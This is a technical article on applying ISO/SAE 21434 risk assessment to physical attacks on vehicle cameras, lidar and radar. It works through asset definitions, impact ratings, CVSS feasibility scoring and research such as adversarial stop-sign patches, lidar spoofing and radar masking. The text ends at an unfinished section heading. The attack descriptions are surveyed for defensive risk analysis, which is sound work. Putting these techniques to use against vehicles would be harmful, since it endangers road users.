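# Threat analysis and risk assessment of attacks on vehicle cameras, lidar and radar under ISO/SAE 21434

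## What the standard asks for and what perception attacks are

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineering association SAE International published the international standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, in August 2021. It covers the electrical and electronic systems of series-production vehicles from concept to decommissioning. Clause 15 contains methods for a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), in which engineers work out how an attacker could compromise a vehicle function, how much harm would follow and how easily the attack would succeed. They then combine the harm and the ease into a risk value, a whole number from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

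A perception attack is a deliberate change to what a vehicle's camera, lidar or radar senses, made from outside the vehicle without entering its computers. An example is a sticker on a stop sign. Automotive threat analysis developed around attackers who enter the vehicle's network, for example through a cellular connection or a diagnostic socket. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, observe that the established methods work mainly at the level of architecture, software and networks. Applying these methods' rating scales to a sticker takes some interpretation, which affects the result.

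### From sensor signals to a list of objects

An automated car must perceive its surroundings before it can steer or brake. Software finds lane markings, traffic signs, vehicles and pedestrians in camera images, but less reliably in darkness and bad weather. Lidar (light detection and ranging) emits laser pulses and times their return. Each return gives the distance to one point, and the points together form a three-dimensional "point cloud". Radar uses radio waves to measure distance, speed and direction over long ranges and in poor weather, but with less spatial detail than a camera or lidar.

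*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides the processing into four stages. The sensors first capture raw data. Software then filters and synchronizes the data, corrects for the position of each sensor and, in many designs, merges the streams. Next, machine-learning models and fixed rules detect, classify, locate and track objects in the data. The final stage produces a list of objects, each with a position, a velocity and a label such as "pedestrian" or "truck". Planning software uses this list to choose a path, from which the car derives its throttle, steering and brake commands. If the list contains a pedestrian twenty metres ahead, the car brakes even if nobody is there.

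The point at which the sensor streams merge affects security. Some designs combine raw data or intermediate features from several sensors before any sensor has produced its own result, so a disturbance in one stream can spread into the shared representation. Other designs process each sensor's data into a separate decision and then compare the decisions, which makes cross-checking easier but loses some of the benefit of joint processing. Equipment also varies widely between manufacturers. Gupta and Passerone count 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar in Tesla's current system, and 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars in Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi system. The same false signal can therefore have quite different effects in two cars, and a rating for one design does not carry over to another.

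### Three ways to interfere from outside

An attacker can interfere with this process by altering the scene, by overwhelming a sensor or by feeding a sensor false signals.

Altering the scene means changing a physical object and leaving the sensor alone. The camera or lidar measures the changed object correctly, but a model then misclassifies the data. In one experiment that Gupta and Passerone review, a team printed stop signs with a computed pattern, and a widely used object detector consistently mislabelled them. Another team used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which the classifier then reported as 80 km/h. Patterns resembling dirt on the road surface made a lane-centring system steer left. The approach also works on lidar, where 3D-printed polyhedrons led detection models to report vehicles.

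Overwhelming a sensor deprives the car of usable data for as long as the interference lasts. A bright light can blind a camera, a laser can disrupt a lidar, and radio noise can jam a radar. This typically leaves a gap in the list of detected objects or triggers a sensor failure warning, rather than creating a convincing false object. Fog and heavy rain can have much the same effect without an attacker. Gupta and Passerone treat weather as a condition that may amplify or hide an attack.

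Spoofing sends false signals to a sensor to add nonexistent objects to the object list or move real ones. A lidar calculates distance from the arrival time of a pulse, so an attacker can fire suitably timed laser pulses to add points on an empty road. Radar is vulnerable to false radio echoes for a similar reason. Adding a camera does not always help. In the "frustum attack", researchers placed false lidar points that were consistent with the camera image. They evaluated the attack on three lidar-only designs and five models that fuse camera and lidar data.

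These groups overlap somewhat. The GhostStripe attack, for example, could be classed as an altered scene or a false signal. It uses flickering light-emitting diodes to exploit the way many cameras record an image line by line. The recorded image of a traffic sign shows coloured stripes, but the sign looks normal to a person.

Gupta and Passerone rate the capability an attacker needs as low for a camera, with a printed patch as the example. They rate it as medium for a lidar, where the attacker needs a calibrated laser, and medium to high for a radar, where the attacker needs a software-defined radio (a transmitter whose signals a program generates). These ratings are general judgements from a survey and do not use the scales of a TARA.

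### The activities of a TARA

Breier and Hou list seven activities: identifying the assets, identifying the threats to them, rating the impact, looking for attack paths, rating how feasible each path is, determining the risk value and deciding how to treat the risk. Clause 15 of the standard presents them in the same order, according to the contents list of ISO's final draft. Annex H applies them to a headlamp system, and Marques, Villela and colleagues (2026) retell two of the annex's cases from start to finish in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis*.

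Before the first activity, engineers define the item, meaning the component or set of components that implements a vehicle function. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, explain that the definition covers the item's boundary, functions, preliminary architecture and any assumptions about security. The headlamp item switches the lamps on and off when the driver chooses, and changes from high beam to low beam when a camera detects an approaching car.

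**Asset identification.** An asset is an object that has or contributes to value. In the headlamp system, the message that requests the lamp to go on or off is an asset. Engineers identify which of the asset's cybersecurity properties need protection, usually confidentiality, integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (it is there when needed). They also describe the damage scenario, which is the harm to a road user if such a property is lost. If the lamp request loses its integrity, the headlamps may go out on a dark road and the car may hit a tree.

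**Threat scenario identification.** A threat scenario is the potential cause of that loss. Here, somebody forges a signal that switches the lamp off. Teams find threat scenarios through expert discussion or with a checklist. A common checklist is STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme whose initials stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. One threat scenario can lead to several damage scenarios.

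**Impact rating.** Impact is an estimate of how large the damage or physical harm would be. Engineers rate the safety, financial, operational and privacy consequences of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe. The collision with the tree has a severe safety impact. A second damage scenario, in which the headlamps stay on low beam all night, has a moderate operational impact.

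**Attack path analysis.** An attack path is the set of deliberate actions that realizes a threat scenario. To forge the lamp request, the attacker compromises the navigation unit over Bluetooth and makes it transmit malicious control signals, which a gateway unit forwards to the switch that powers the lamp. Engineers can search for such paths from the top down, working from the threat scenario to its possible causes, or from the bottom up, starting with known vulnerabilities. A perception attack usually has a much shorter path. For instance, a bright lamp placed beside the road might register in the headlamp system's camera as an approaching car and keep the beam low, without any electronic intrusion.

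Attack feasibility describes how easily an attacker can carry out an attack path, on a scale of very low, low, medium and high. A high rating means that the attack takes little effort. The forged lamp request is rated medium. Flooding the vehicle's internal network with messages, so that the information about approaching cars never arrives, is rated low. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard gives the example of assigning the scenario the highest of their ratings. This makes sense if the attacker can choose the easiest path.

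**Risk value determination.** The engineers use a matrix or a formula to get the risk value from the impact and the feasibility. A threat scenario that leads to more than one damage scenario gets a separate value for each. The forged lamp request has a risk value of 4, and the flooded network has a value of 2.

**Risk treatment decision.** The manufacturer then avoids, reduces, shares or retains the risk. It could avoid the headlamp risk by removing the Bluetooth interface, or reduce it by having the switch check where each message came from. When the manufacturer shares a risk, or retains it on the basis of assumptions, it records the reason in a cybersecurity claim.

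### The example risk matrix

Annex H contains the following matrix, in the form that Marques and colleagues give.

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low feasibility | Medium feasibility | High feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a severe impact, the risk value rises by one with each step up in feasibility, so an attack that could kill somebody can have a value from 2 to 5. The highest feasibility level gives the 5, which appears in only one of the matrix's sixteen cells. For a major impact, the value is one lower than for a severe impact at every feasibility level. For a moderate impact, it is the same at low and medium feasibility, and for a negligible impact it is always 1.

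Impact ratings for similar cases can easily differ by one step. Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020), in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, worked from a draft of the standard and rated the safety impact of headlamps going out during a night drive as major. The published example rates a similar case as severe. At medium feasibility, the lower rating reduces the risk value from 4 to 3.

For threat scenarios with a risk value of 1, the lowest, the standard lets a manufacturer omit the detailed requirements on the cybersecurity concept, product development and validation. The risk still needs treatment if it has security consequences, but possibly with less rigour. Under the example matrix, a threat scenario with a severe impact never qualifies for this relief, while one with a major impact qualifies if its feasibility is very low.

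### Requirements and examples

The standard labels its provisions as requirements (RQ), recommendations (RC) or permissions (PM). For the TARA, it sets four levels each for impact and feasibility and a risk value from 1 to 5. It also requires the safety impact to follow the criteria of ISO 26262-3, the concept-phase part of the functional safety standard for road vehicles.

The standard's eight annexes, A to H, are all labelled "informative", which means that they give guidance and create no obligations. They include Annex F on impact, Annex G on attack feasibility, and Annex H, which contains the headlamp example and matrix. Abouelnaga and Jakobs write that the standard presents what to do and not how. For example, it does not prescribe how to rate feasibility. Annex G offers three approaches as examples, based on attack potential, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and the attack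 vector. A company may also design its own matrix.

This freedom changes results even in the standard's own example. Marques and colleagues rescored the two headlamp attacks with data from CAPEC, a public catalogue of more than 500 attack patterns. They added up points for each attack's likelihood and required skill, then read the risk value from their own matrix. The flooding attack's risk value stayed at 2, while the forged lamp request's fell from 4 to 3. They attribute the difference to how they calculate feasibility and suggest that the lower value may be more realistic.

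That explanation is incomplete because the impact rating also contributed. In their matrix, the same feasibility would have given a 4 if the catalogue had listed the severity as very high instead of high. Their scoring also awards more points for more required skill, so an attack that demands more skill counts as more feasible. The exercise is weak evidence that 3 is the better value, but it shows that two teams can follow the same sequence of activities and disagree about the risk.

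### Origins and legal position

Much of the method is older than the standard. The attack-potential approach, which measures the effort an attack needs, derives from ISO/IEC 18045, a methodology for evaluating the security of IT products. That document has continued to develop separately, and its fourth edition, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Evaluation criteria for IT security* (2026), replaced the 2022 edition in May 2026.

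The EVITA research project (E-safety vehicle intrusion protected applications) adapted the attack-potential rating to vehicles and combined it with attack trees, which are diagrams with the attacker's goal at the top and individual attacks on assets at the bottom. EVITA assigns the rating of the easiest attack if any one of several is enough, and of the hardest if the attacker needs all of them. For safety risks, EVITA also rated controllability, meaning the chance that a human response could still avoid the accident. The Annex H matrix has no such input. HEAVENS 2.0, a revision of another automotive framework for threat analysis and risk assessment, added damage scenarios and attack path analysis to align the framework with ISO/SAE 21434.

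The direct predecessor of ISO/SAE 21434 was SAE J3061, a cybersecurity guidebook published in January 2016. Work on an international standard began that year. According to a timeline by NCC Group (2025), a draft followed in February 2020, and the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations (WP.29) adopted its rules on vehicle cybersecurity that June. The published standard supersedes J3061 and is, according to its foreword, a "complete rework of contents and structure".

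ISO describes use of the standard as legally voluntary but increasingly expected in practice because of regulatory pressure and industry habit. The legal requirement comes from UN Regulation No. 155. Breier and Hou explain that this regulation makes a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment for the vehicle conditions of type approval, the official permission a vehicle model needs before sale in countries that apply the regulation. ISO/SAE 21434 is a recognized way to do that risk assessment.

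The 2021 edition was still current in 2026, although the British Standards Institution (BSI) lists the ISO standard as under review. In December 2025, Krzeszewski (2025), co-convener of the joint working group, set out the plans for a second edition in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*. He expected development to start in 2026 and take three years or more, which would put publication in 2029 at the earliest. The group plans to keep the scope and structure and to add guidance on conducting a TARA in various situations, for example from a supplier's viewpoint. It plans to include at least two worked examples so that neither looks like a blueprint. None of the major themes he listed concerns attacks on sensors.

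Two companion documents have taken longer than planned. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, expected both in the first quarter of 2026. TR 8477, the technical report on verification and validation, came out on 25 November 2026. PAS 8475, which covers cybersecurity assurance levels (CAL) and targeted attack feasibility (TAF), was still listed at the approval stage on BSI's committee page, *AUE/32/1*.

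## Describing a perception attack and rating its harm

Before engineers can rate how easily an attack succeeds, they have to describe it in the standard's terms. This is straightforward for a Bluetooth intrusion, because the attacker changes something in the car. If the attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign instead, engineers have to decide what inside the car the sticker has compromised. That decision affects what the feasibility rating measures.

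### Where the item ends

The item consists of electronics and software inside the vehicle. It does not include traffic signs, the road surface or the air through which light, laser pulses and radio waves reach the sensors. According to ISO, a manufacturer may consider external systems such as back-end servers in its analysis, but they are outside the standard's scope.

The sign therefore cannot be an asset of the item, even though it is the only thing the attacker touches. For a camera function, an analyst could name as the asset the raw image, the detector's result for a single frame, or the list of tracked objects that the planning software receives. The later the asset comes in the processing chain from camera to brakes, the more the attacker has to achieve to compromise it. One misread frame corrupts a detector result but is often not enough to remove a sign from the tracked list.

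The item definition brings the vehicle's surroundings, which ISO calls the operational environment, into the analysis, and a team can record assumptions about them. It might assume that traffic signs look as the road authority installed them, or that any pulse arriving at the lidar is an echo of the lidar's own. A perception attack breaks such an assumption. If nobody has written the assumption down, the attack is easy to overlook, because a search that follows the interfaces in an architecture diagram will find the cellular modem and the diagnostic socket but not a traffic sign.

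Analysts must also name which property the asset loses, and published examples differ on this. In *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues list the assets for PRISSMA, a French research project on automated mobility. They say that sensor data needs integrity, and that environment perception, the function that collects and analyses the raw camera, lidar and radar data, needs both integrity and availability. In their review of published attacks, they class a falsely detected obstacle as a loss of integrity and an undetected object as a loss of availability.

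Dede, Naydenov and colleagues (2021) applied the same two properties to attacks on a sign detector they had trained on German road scenes. Their report, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, is a joint publication of the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. A sticker-like patch made the detector classify a "keep right" sign as "priority road", which they count as a loss of integrity. Faint changes across the whole image produced more than 100 detections in a scene with two signs. They count this as a loss of availability, because so many detections can slow the system down or lead the vehicle to ignore real signs. This second attack requires access to the car's internal computer, so it is not a perception attack.

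A stop sign missing from the object list can be classed as a loss of integrity or of availability. Integrity is the more useful label when the planning software receives a list that looks complete and no signal that anything is wrong. A blinded camera, by contrast, may report a fault, and the car can then slow down or stop.

### Attackers who never touch the car

*Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes who might break such assumptions. Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues found earlier attacker models too focused on vehicle communication or on the inside of the vehicle, which leaves out an attacker who deceives a camera by altering a road sign without interacting with the car.

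Their model follows information through four stages. A road object has observable traits such as size and colour, which they call phenotype data. Sensors acquire a physical signal from the object, software processes the measurements into tracked objects, and the system stores the tracks and its algorithms. A "Ground Truth Falsifier" changes the object's traits, for instance by forging road markings. An "Illusionist" delays, replays or forges the signal on its way to the sensor, while a "Blinder" blocks the signal or pushes its intensity outside the range the sensor can handle. These three profiles correspond to the altered scene, the spoofed signal and the overwhelmed sensor, respectively. An "Evil Sensor Calibrator" repositions the sensor or changes its settings, which requires access to the vehicle and so goes beyond a perception attack.

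Monteuuis and colleagues also describe each attacker by membership, motivation, scope, method and goal. They class a person who alters signs to fool sensors as an outsider who is malicious, local, active and indirect, where "indirect" means that the attacker reaches the car through another object. If someone alters a sign only for fun, the goal is direct because the sign itself is the target.

In a TARA, an attack path has to be deliberate. A vandal with no interest in cars can cause the same misreading without following an attack path. Monteuuis and colleagues count bad weather as a "passive attacker", but under ISO/SAE 21434 an attacker has to be a person, group or organization. Graffiti and fog may still be hazards, but they belong mainly to safety engineering.

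### A stop sign with a sticker

Suppose a driverless taxi approaches a junction at 30 mph. Its lane has a stop sign, and the crossing traffic has priority. An analyst could describe a perception attack on the taxi as follows.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | The function that stops the car at stop signs: front camera, detection and tracking software, planning software and brake control |
| Operational environment | The sign, the road and the light. The team assumes that signs look as the road authority installed them, and the car has no map entry for this one |
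| Asset | The list of tracked objects that the planning software receives |
| Property violated | Integrity |
| Threat scenario | Somebody alters the sign so that the list contains no stop sign while the car still has room to brake |
| Damage scenario | The car enters the junction without stopping and hits a crossing car, whose occupants suffer life-threatening injuries |
| Attack path | Study the camera and detection model or a similar model; compute a pattern; test printed versions at several distances and in different light; print the sticker; attach it to the sign |

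The attack path resembles a scenario that Dede and colleagues wrote for altered signs and road markings. Their scenario includes a further step, in which passing cars misclassify the sign and react to it. The table omits that step because it is a consequence of the attack rather than an action by the attacker. The path ends when the sticker is on the sign, since the attacker has nothing more to do and may be far away when the taxi arrives.

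ISO defines a weakness as a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour. A weakness becomes a vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it as part of an attack path. A detector's sensitivity to certain patterns is a characteristic it acquired in training, so unlike a typical software flaw, it has no faulty line of code to correct.

The taxi might also hit a pedestrian, or cross an empty junction and incur a fine. Each outcome is a separate damage scenario. Conversely, *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) points out that several threat scenarios can lead to the same damage. A laser aimed at the camera or a forged message on the vehicle's network could cause the same collision at the junction. The table does not set the feasibility ratings of these attacks.

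### A false lidar obstacle and a missing radar target

For a false lidar obstacle, the item could be automated driving on a motorway. The asset is again the tracked object list, and the attack threatens its integrity. In the threat scenario, an attacker adds a nonexistent vehicle to the list. In the damage scenario, the car brakes hard and the car behind runs into it. The attacker has to learn the lidar's wavelength and timing, set up a laser with a view of the sensor, and fire timed pulses at the moving sensor.

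*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on sensor attacks, describes two ways such pulses could trigger braking. A false vehicle directly ahead would trigger it at once, but placing an object within 5 metres of a modern lidar remains difficult. An attacker could instead create a moving false vehicle at medium range, so that the car's prediction software projects its movement into the car's path. This requires false echoes that remain consistent over many scans. An analyst would record the two routes as separate attack paths under one threat scenario.

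When an attack suppresses a radar target, the radar fails to report a real vehicle. The item could be automatic emergency braking, and the asset could be the radar's list of detections, which loses its availability. In the threat scenario, an attacker masks the echo from the vehicle ahead with a stronger signal. In the damage scenario, the car fails to brake and hits that vehicle. To carry out the attack, the attacker estimates the radar's waveform, brings a transmitter close enough to saturate the receiver, and keeps transmitting throughout the approach.

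In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, this attack leads to a collision if the car relies on radar alone. A camera may still detect the vehicle ahead. The radar may also report interference and switch off the braking function. The analyst would then write a different damage scenario, in which the driver loses an assistance function but does not necessarily crash.

### Four categories and four levels

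The team next rates each damage scenario in the four impact categories by its consequences for road users. ISO includes vehicle owners in this group, as well as passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and motorists. An owner's wrecked car therefore counts as financial damage, but the manufacturer's recall costs do not. According to Abouelnaga and Jakobs, a company can add further categories if it justifies them.

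The safety criteria follow ISO 26262, which sorts injuries into severity classes. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) reproduces the wording of classes S1 to S3. The classes correspond to the impact levels as follows.

| Safety impact | Injuries | ISO 26262 class |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Life-threatening, survival uncertain | S3 |
| Major | Severe and life-threatening, survival probable | S2 |
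| Moderate | Light and moderate | S1 |
| Negligible | None | S0 |

The stop-sign collision has a severe safety impact. Its financial and operational impacts might be major, since the owner loses the use of a vehicle, and its privacy impact is negligible. These other categories are harder to rate than injuries. The EVITA project defined a low financial loss as roughly €10, a moderate one as €100 and a heavy one as €1,000. On that scale, almost any collision causes a heavy financial loss.

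A damage scenario should include the circumstances because they can change its rating. Dantas and colleagues rated a headlamp failure during a night drive as major for safety, but gave a moderate rating to a lamp that the driver cannot switch on in the morning. Similarly, a false obstacle in front of a parked taxi strands its passengers, which is mainly operational damage, but the same obstacle on a motorway can cause a serious crash. Dede and colleagues give altered signs and markings a single impact rating of "medium to high" and explain that the impact depends on the marking. In a TARA, such a range is a sign that the analyst has combined several damage scenarios and should separate them.

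The severity of an error also depends on its direction, which a description such as "speed sign misread" leaves out. Abouelnaga and Jakobs applied EVITA to a speed-limit function that receives its limits by radio. They rated the safety severity of false notifications of a lower limit 2 out of 4, for light or moderate injuries in several vehicles. They rated an attack that raised the limit 3.

### Whether the driver can reduce the rating

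ISO 26262 combines severity with exposure, which is how often the vehicle is in the hazardous situation, and controllability, which is how well the people involved can avoid harm. The case for counting exposure is weaker for attacks, because an attacker with a sticker can choose the junction with the worst view of crossing traffic, even if such junctions are rare.

Controllability is harder to settle. According to LDRA's *ISO SAE 21434 software certification for automotive cybersecurity*, a page by a vendor of software-testing tools, the safety ratings use the same impact metric as ISO 26262, which suggests that they use only its severity classes. Abouelnaga and Jakobs don't mention controllability in their summary of the standard's activities. EVITA gives it four levels, from C1, at which an average human response can avoid the accident, to C4, at which nobody can. Since the Annex H matrix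 leaves controllability out, a team that wants to give credit for an attentive driver would have to lower the impact rating, and should record why, because the final risk value doesn't show that the driver was considered.

In a car with driver assistance, the driver may recognize the stop sign despite the sticker and brake. If the team therefore expects only light injuries, the safety impact falls from severe to moderate, and at high attack feasibility the risk value in the example matrix falls from 5 to 3. The driverless taxi has no driver to brake. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* observes that drivers become less available to control a hazard as automation increases, which pushes some systems into higher safety integrity levels under ISO 26262. A manufacturer that reuses an assisted car's perception system in a driverless car should therefore reassess the impact ratings.

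Even with a driver on board, the credit for driver intervention has limits. If the vehicle brakes hard for a false obstacle, its driver has little time to override the braking, and the driver behind has to prevent the crash. A driver who relies on the system may also react late to a missing sign. Assuming that drivers will intervene is more defensible for a dashboard sign display than for a system that brakes and steers by itself.

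### From a misread frame to a crash

One mislabeled camera frame is not a damage scenario, because the error harms nobody if the next frame corrects it. For years, however, researchers mostly reported the success of attacks on object detectors frame by frame.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether such successes make a car run a stop sign. They selected three published attacks against four publicly available object detectors and printed the patterns on full-size stop signs. Where they had to reproduce an attack themselves, the results were close to the original. One reproduced attack hid the sign in 61.0% of cases, compared with about 63.5% in the earlier paper. They filmed the signs while driving past them, at distances from 45 down to 4 metres, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each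 of nine distance bands.

A driving simulator then dropped stop-sign detections at random, using these rates as the probabilities. An object tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and conventional speed and steering controllers ran downstream of the detector. The team tested each attack ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, and the car never crossed the stop line. Yet the attacks' success rates, averaged over the distance bands, were between 41.0% and 71.2% for four of the five combinations of attack and detector, and 5.2% for the fifth.

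The tracker explains most of the gap. It deletes an object only after a set number of consecutive frames without a detection, which is six in Apollo. The car needs *d* = *v*²/2*a* to stop, where *d* is the distance, *v* its speed and *a* its deceleration. Braking from 30 mph at 6 m/s² takes about 15 metres. One detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. If frames are independent, as they were in the simulation, the chance of missing the sign in six given frames in a row is 0.096⁶, or less than one in a million.

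The averages were also misleading. For the attack with the 71.2% success rate, five of the nine distance bands were beyond 20 metres, where the detector did not find even an unaltered sign. Wang and colleagues counted misses in those bands as successes. In the range that matters for braking, the success rate was 33.1%.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's approach to the sign. The apparent size of a sign is *s* = *fL*/*D*, where *f* is the camera's focal length, *L* the sign's real size and *D* its distance. At constant speed, a camera therefore records far more frames in which the sign is small and distant than large and near, and the number of frames at a given size is proportional to 1/*s*². Earlier attackers had optimized their patterns as if all sizes were equally common. Wang and colleagues weighted the sizes by 1/*s*² and excluded distances at which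 the car could no longer stop or the detector could not yet detect a normal sign.

With both the weighting and the restricted range, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of runs on average across the six combinations of attack and speed for which it reliably stopped without an attack. Results for individual combinations ranged from 10% to 100%. The weighting alone gave about 20%, and the restricted range alone about 28%. For the attack with the misleading average, the success rate within the critical range rose from 33.1% to 84.6%.

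The original result of no violations does not hold for every braking rate or attack. When the team reduced the deceleration to 3.4 m/s² at 35 mph, an unimproved attack made the car run the sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. At that deceleration the car needs about 36 metres to stop, and the attack worked much better at such distances. A published T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians caused collisions in about 47% of runs on average before any redesign and about 82% afterwards. All of these driving tests were simulated. Crossing a stop line also leads to a collision only if somebody is crossing.

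The study supports the time condition in the threat scenario above. If the analyst had named a single detection as the asset, any of the published stickers would have realized the threat scenario, and the analyst would have combined the high feasibility of a misread frame with the severe impact of a collision. With the tracked list as the asset, the attacker has to keep the sign hidden over the distance in which the car could brake. A TARA has no separate field for the likelihood that a crossing car is present, and neither impact nor feasibility measures it. An analyst can add the choice of a busy junction to the attack path, or rate a separate damage scenario in which the car only crosses the line.

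Zhang and colleagues extended the question to other sensors in 2025. They selected 121 papers on attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack, they drew a graph linking the physical interference to the resulting errors, and those errors to braking, a collision or another outcome. Each link has a condition. Under one rule, an attack that succeeds in less than 90% of frames has at most medium continuity. Under another, braking or a collision requires an error close to the vehicle. A misread traffic sign leads to a traffic violation only in certain situations and only if the car has no map data to contradict the camera.

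Of 59 attacks on object detection or localization, the original researchers had tested only 4 against sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors. Most published success rates therefore apply to a simpler car than the one the analyst is assessing. Fusion would not necessarily stop the other 55 attacks, since some attacks can defeat it.

Later stages of processing can also make an error worse. A tracker that fills gaps in the detection of a real sign can also fill gaps in the detection of a false obstacle, so an intermittent false echo may become a continuous one. In a demonstration on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues switched the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second, and the tracker discarded the car's track and its predicted path. In another demonstration, a one-second delay in the lidar data made a fusion model miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. These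 are single illustrative cases, and the team says further real-world tests are needed to judge their feasibility.

Fifteen specialists each reviewed a graph for a paper they had written or knew well. On each measure of correctness, at least 90% found the graphs correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. The graphs can thus help an analyst find the conditions that belong in an attack path, but they do not give the probability of a crash. They also apply only to systems with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, not to end-to-end driving, in which a single model may turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. An end-to-end car may have no object list to name as an asset, so the analyst would have to choose another, such as the integrity of the planned path.

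## Ratings by attack vector and by CVSS: why a sticker scores as very hard

The team analysing the driverless taxi now has a severe damage scenario and an attack path that ends with a sticker on a stop sign. It still has to rate how easily somebody could carry out the attack. Annex G offers two quick methods. The attack vector method uses only the kind of access the attacker needs, and the CVSS method combines this access with three further inputs in a formula. Under both, the sticker can receive the lowest of the four ratings, the same as an attack that takes a laboratory and months of work.

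### Rating by attack vector

The attack vector is the kind of access an attack needs: network, adjacent, local or physical. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe it as the logical and physical distance between the attacker and the component, and summarize the rule as "the more remote, the higher rating". With the mapping that Breier and Hou give, the example matrix produces the following risk values.

| Attack vector | Example of access | Attack feasibility | Risk value at severe impact |
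|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Cellular connection | High | 5 |
| Adjacent | Bluetooth or Wi-Fi | Medium | 4 |
| Local | A program or file on the system itself | Low | 3 |
| Physical | Handling the component | Very low | 2 |

The attack vector is the only input to this approach, so a Bluetooth intrusion is rated medium whether it takes an hour or a year. This makes the approach fast. A team can also use it early in a project, because an architecture diagram shows which interfaces a component has. The time and equipment an attack needs depend on the finished implementation, which may not exist yet.

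### Rating by CVSS exploitability

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a scoring system for software flaws. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains it, and FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* defines the version discussed below. Security teams use the scores, which run from 0 to 10, to help decide which flaws to repair first. A full base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage follows. A TARA rates damage separately, so Annex G takes only the first part, the exploitability *E*:

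*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

*V* is the attack vector. *C* is the attack complexity, which is high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. *P* is the level of privileges the attacker must already have, such as a user account or administrator rights. *U* is whether another person must do something, such as open a file. The constant 8.22 only sets the scale. Each possible rating of these four factors has a fixed weight, and a larger weight means an easier attack.

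| Metric | Weights in CVSS v3.1 |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (*V*) | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (*C*) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (*P*) | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (*U*) | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 0.75 as the largest weight for the attack vector, which would limit *E* to 3.43. Breier and Hou report a maximum of 3.89, which requires a weight of 0.85. CVSS also has higher weights for low and high privileges if a flaw in one component lets the attacker affect another. This does not change the score of a perception attack, which needs no privileges.

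*Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues, 2022) works through an example for a robot used as a test platform for automated driving. The attacker joins the vehicle's open Wi-Fi network and injects braking commands, and another vehicle runs into the back of it. The vector is adjacent because the attacker must be within Wi-Fi range. The network has no password, so the complexity is low and the attacker needs no privileges. The attack also needs no action from anyone else. The result is 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.835, which Ebrahimi and colleagues rate as medium under Annex G. They rate the safety impact as major, so the risk value in the example matrix would be 3.

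The formula was designed for this kind of attack. Every metric has an obvious value that reflects the attacker's work. A password on the Wi-Fi network, for example, could raise the complexity or the privileges required, which would lower *E*.

### Why a physical path can never score above very low

The formula multiplies its inputs, so one small weight keeps the product small. The weight for a physical vector is less than a quarter of the weight for a network vector. Breier and Hou showed that this fixes the rating of every physical attack path. They studied attacks on chips, such as recovering a secret key from a processor's power consumption, but their proof uses only the weights.

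Suppose that everything else favours the attacker: low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction. The product of these three weights is 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.556. With *V* = 0.20, this gives

*E* ≤ 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 = 0.91.

Annex G rates values up to 1.05 as very low, so even the easiest possible physical attack gets that rating. The weight for a physical vector would have to be about 0.23 for the easiest attack to get a higher rating.

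For the other vectors, the maximum is 2.52 (local), 2.84 (adjacent) and 3.89 (network). Converting these values into ratings also requires the upper thresholds. If the four bands divide the formula's range of 0.12 to 3.89 equally, the boundaries are about 1.06, 2.00 and 2.95. These fit both the limit of 1.05 for very low and the medium rating that Ebrahimi and colleagues give to 2.835.

Only a network attack can be rated high. An adjacent attack cannot exceed 2.84, which is medium, and a local attack cannot exceed 2.52. Of the 48 combinations of answers in the table, only one is rated high: a network vector with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction. Changing any one of those answers lowers *E* to 2.84 or less.

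### Which vector does a sticker have?

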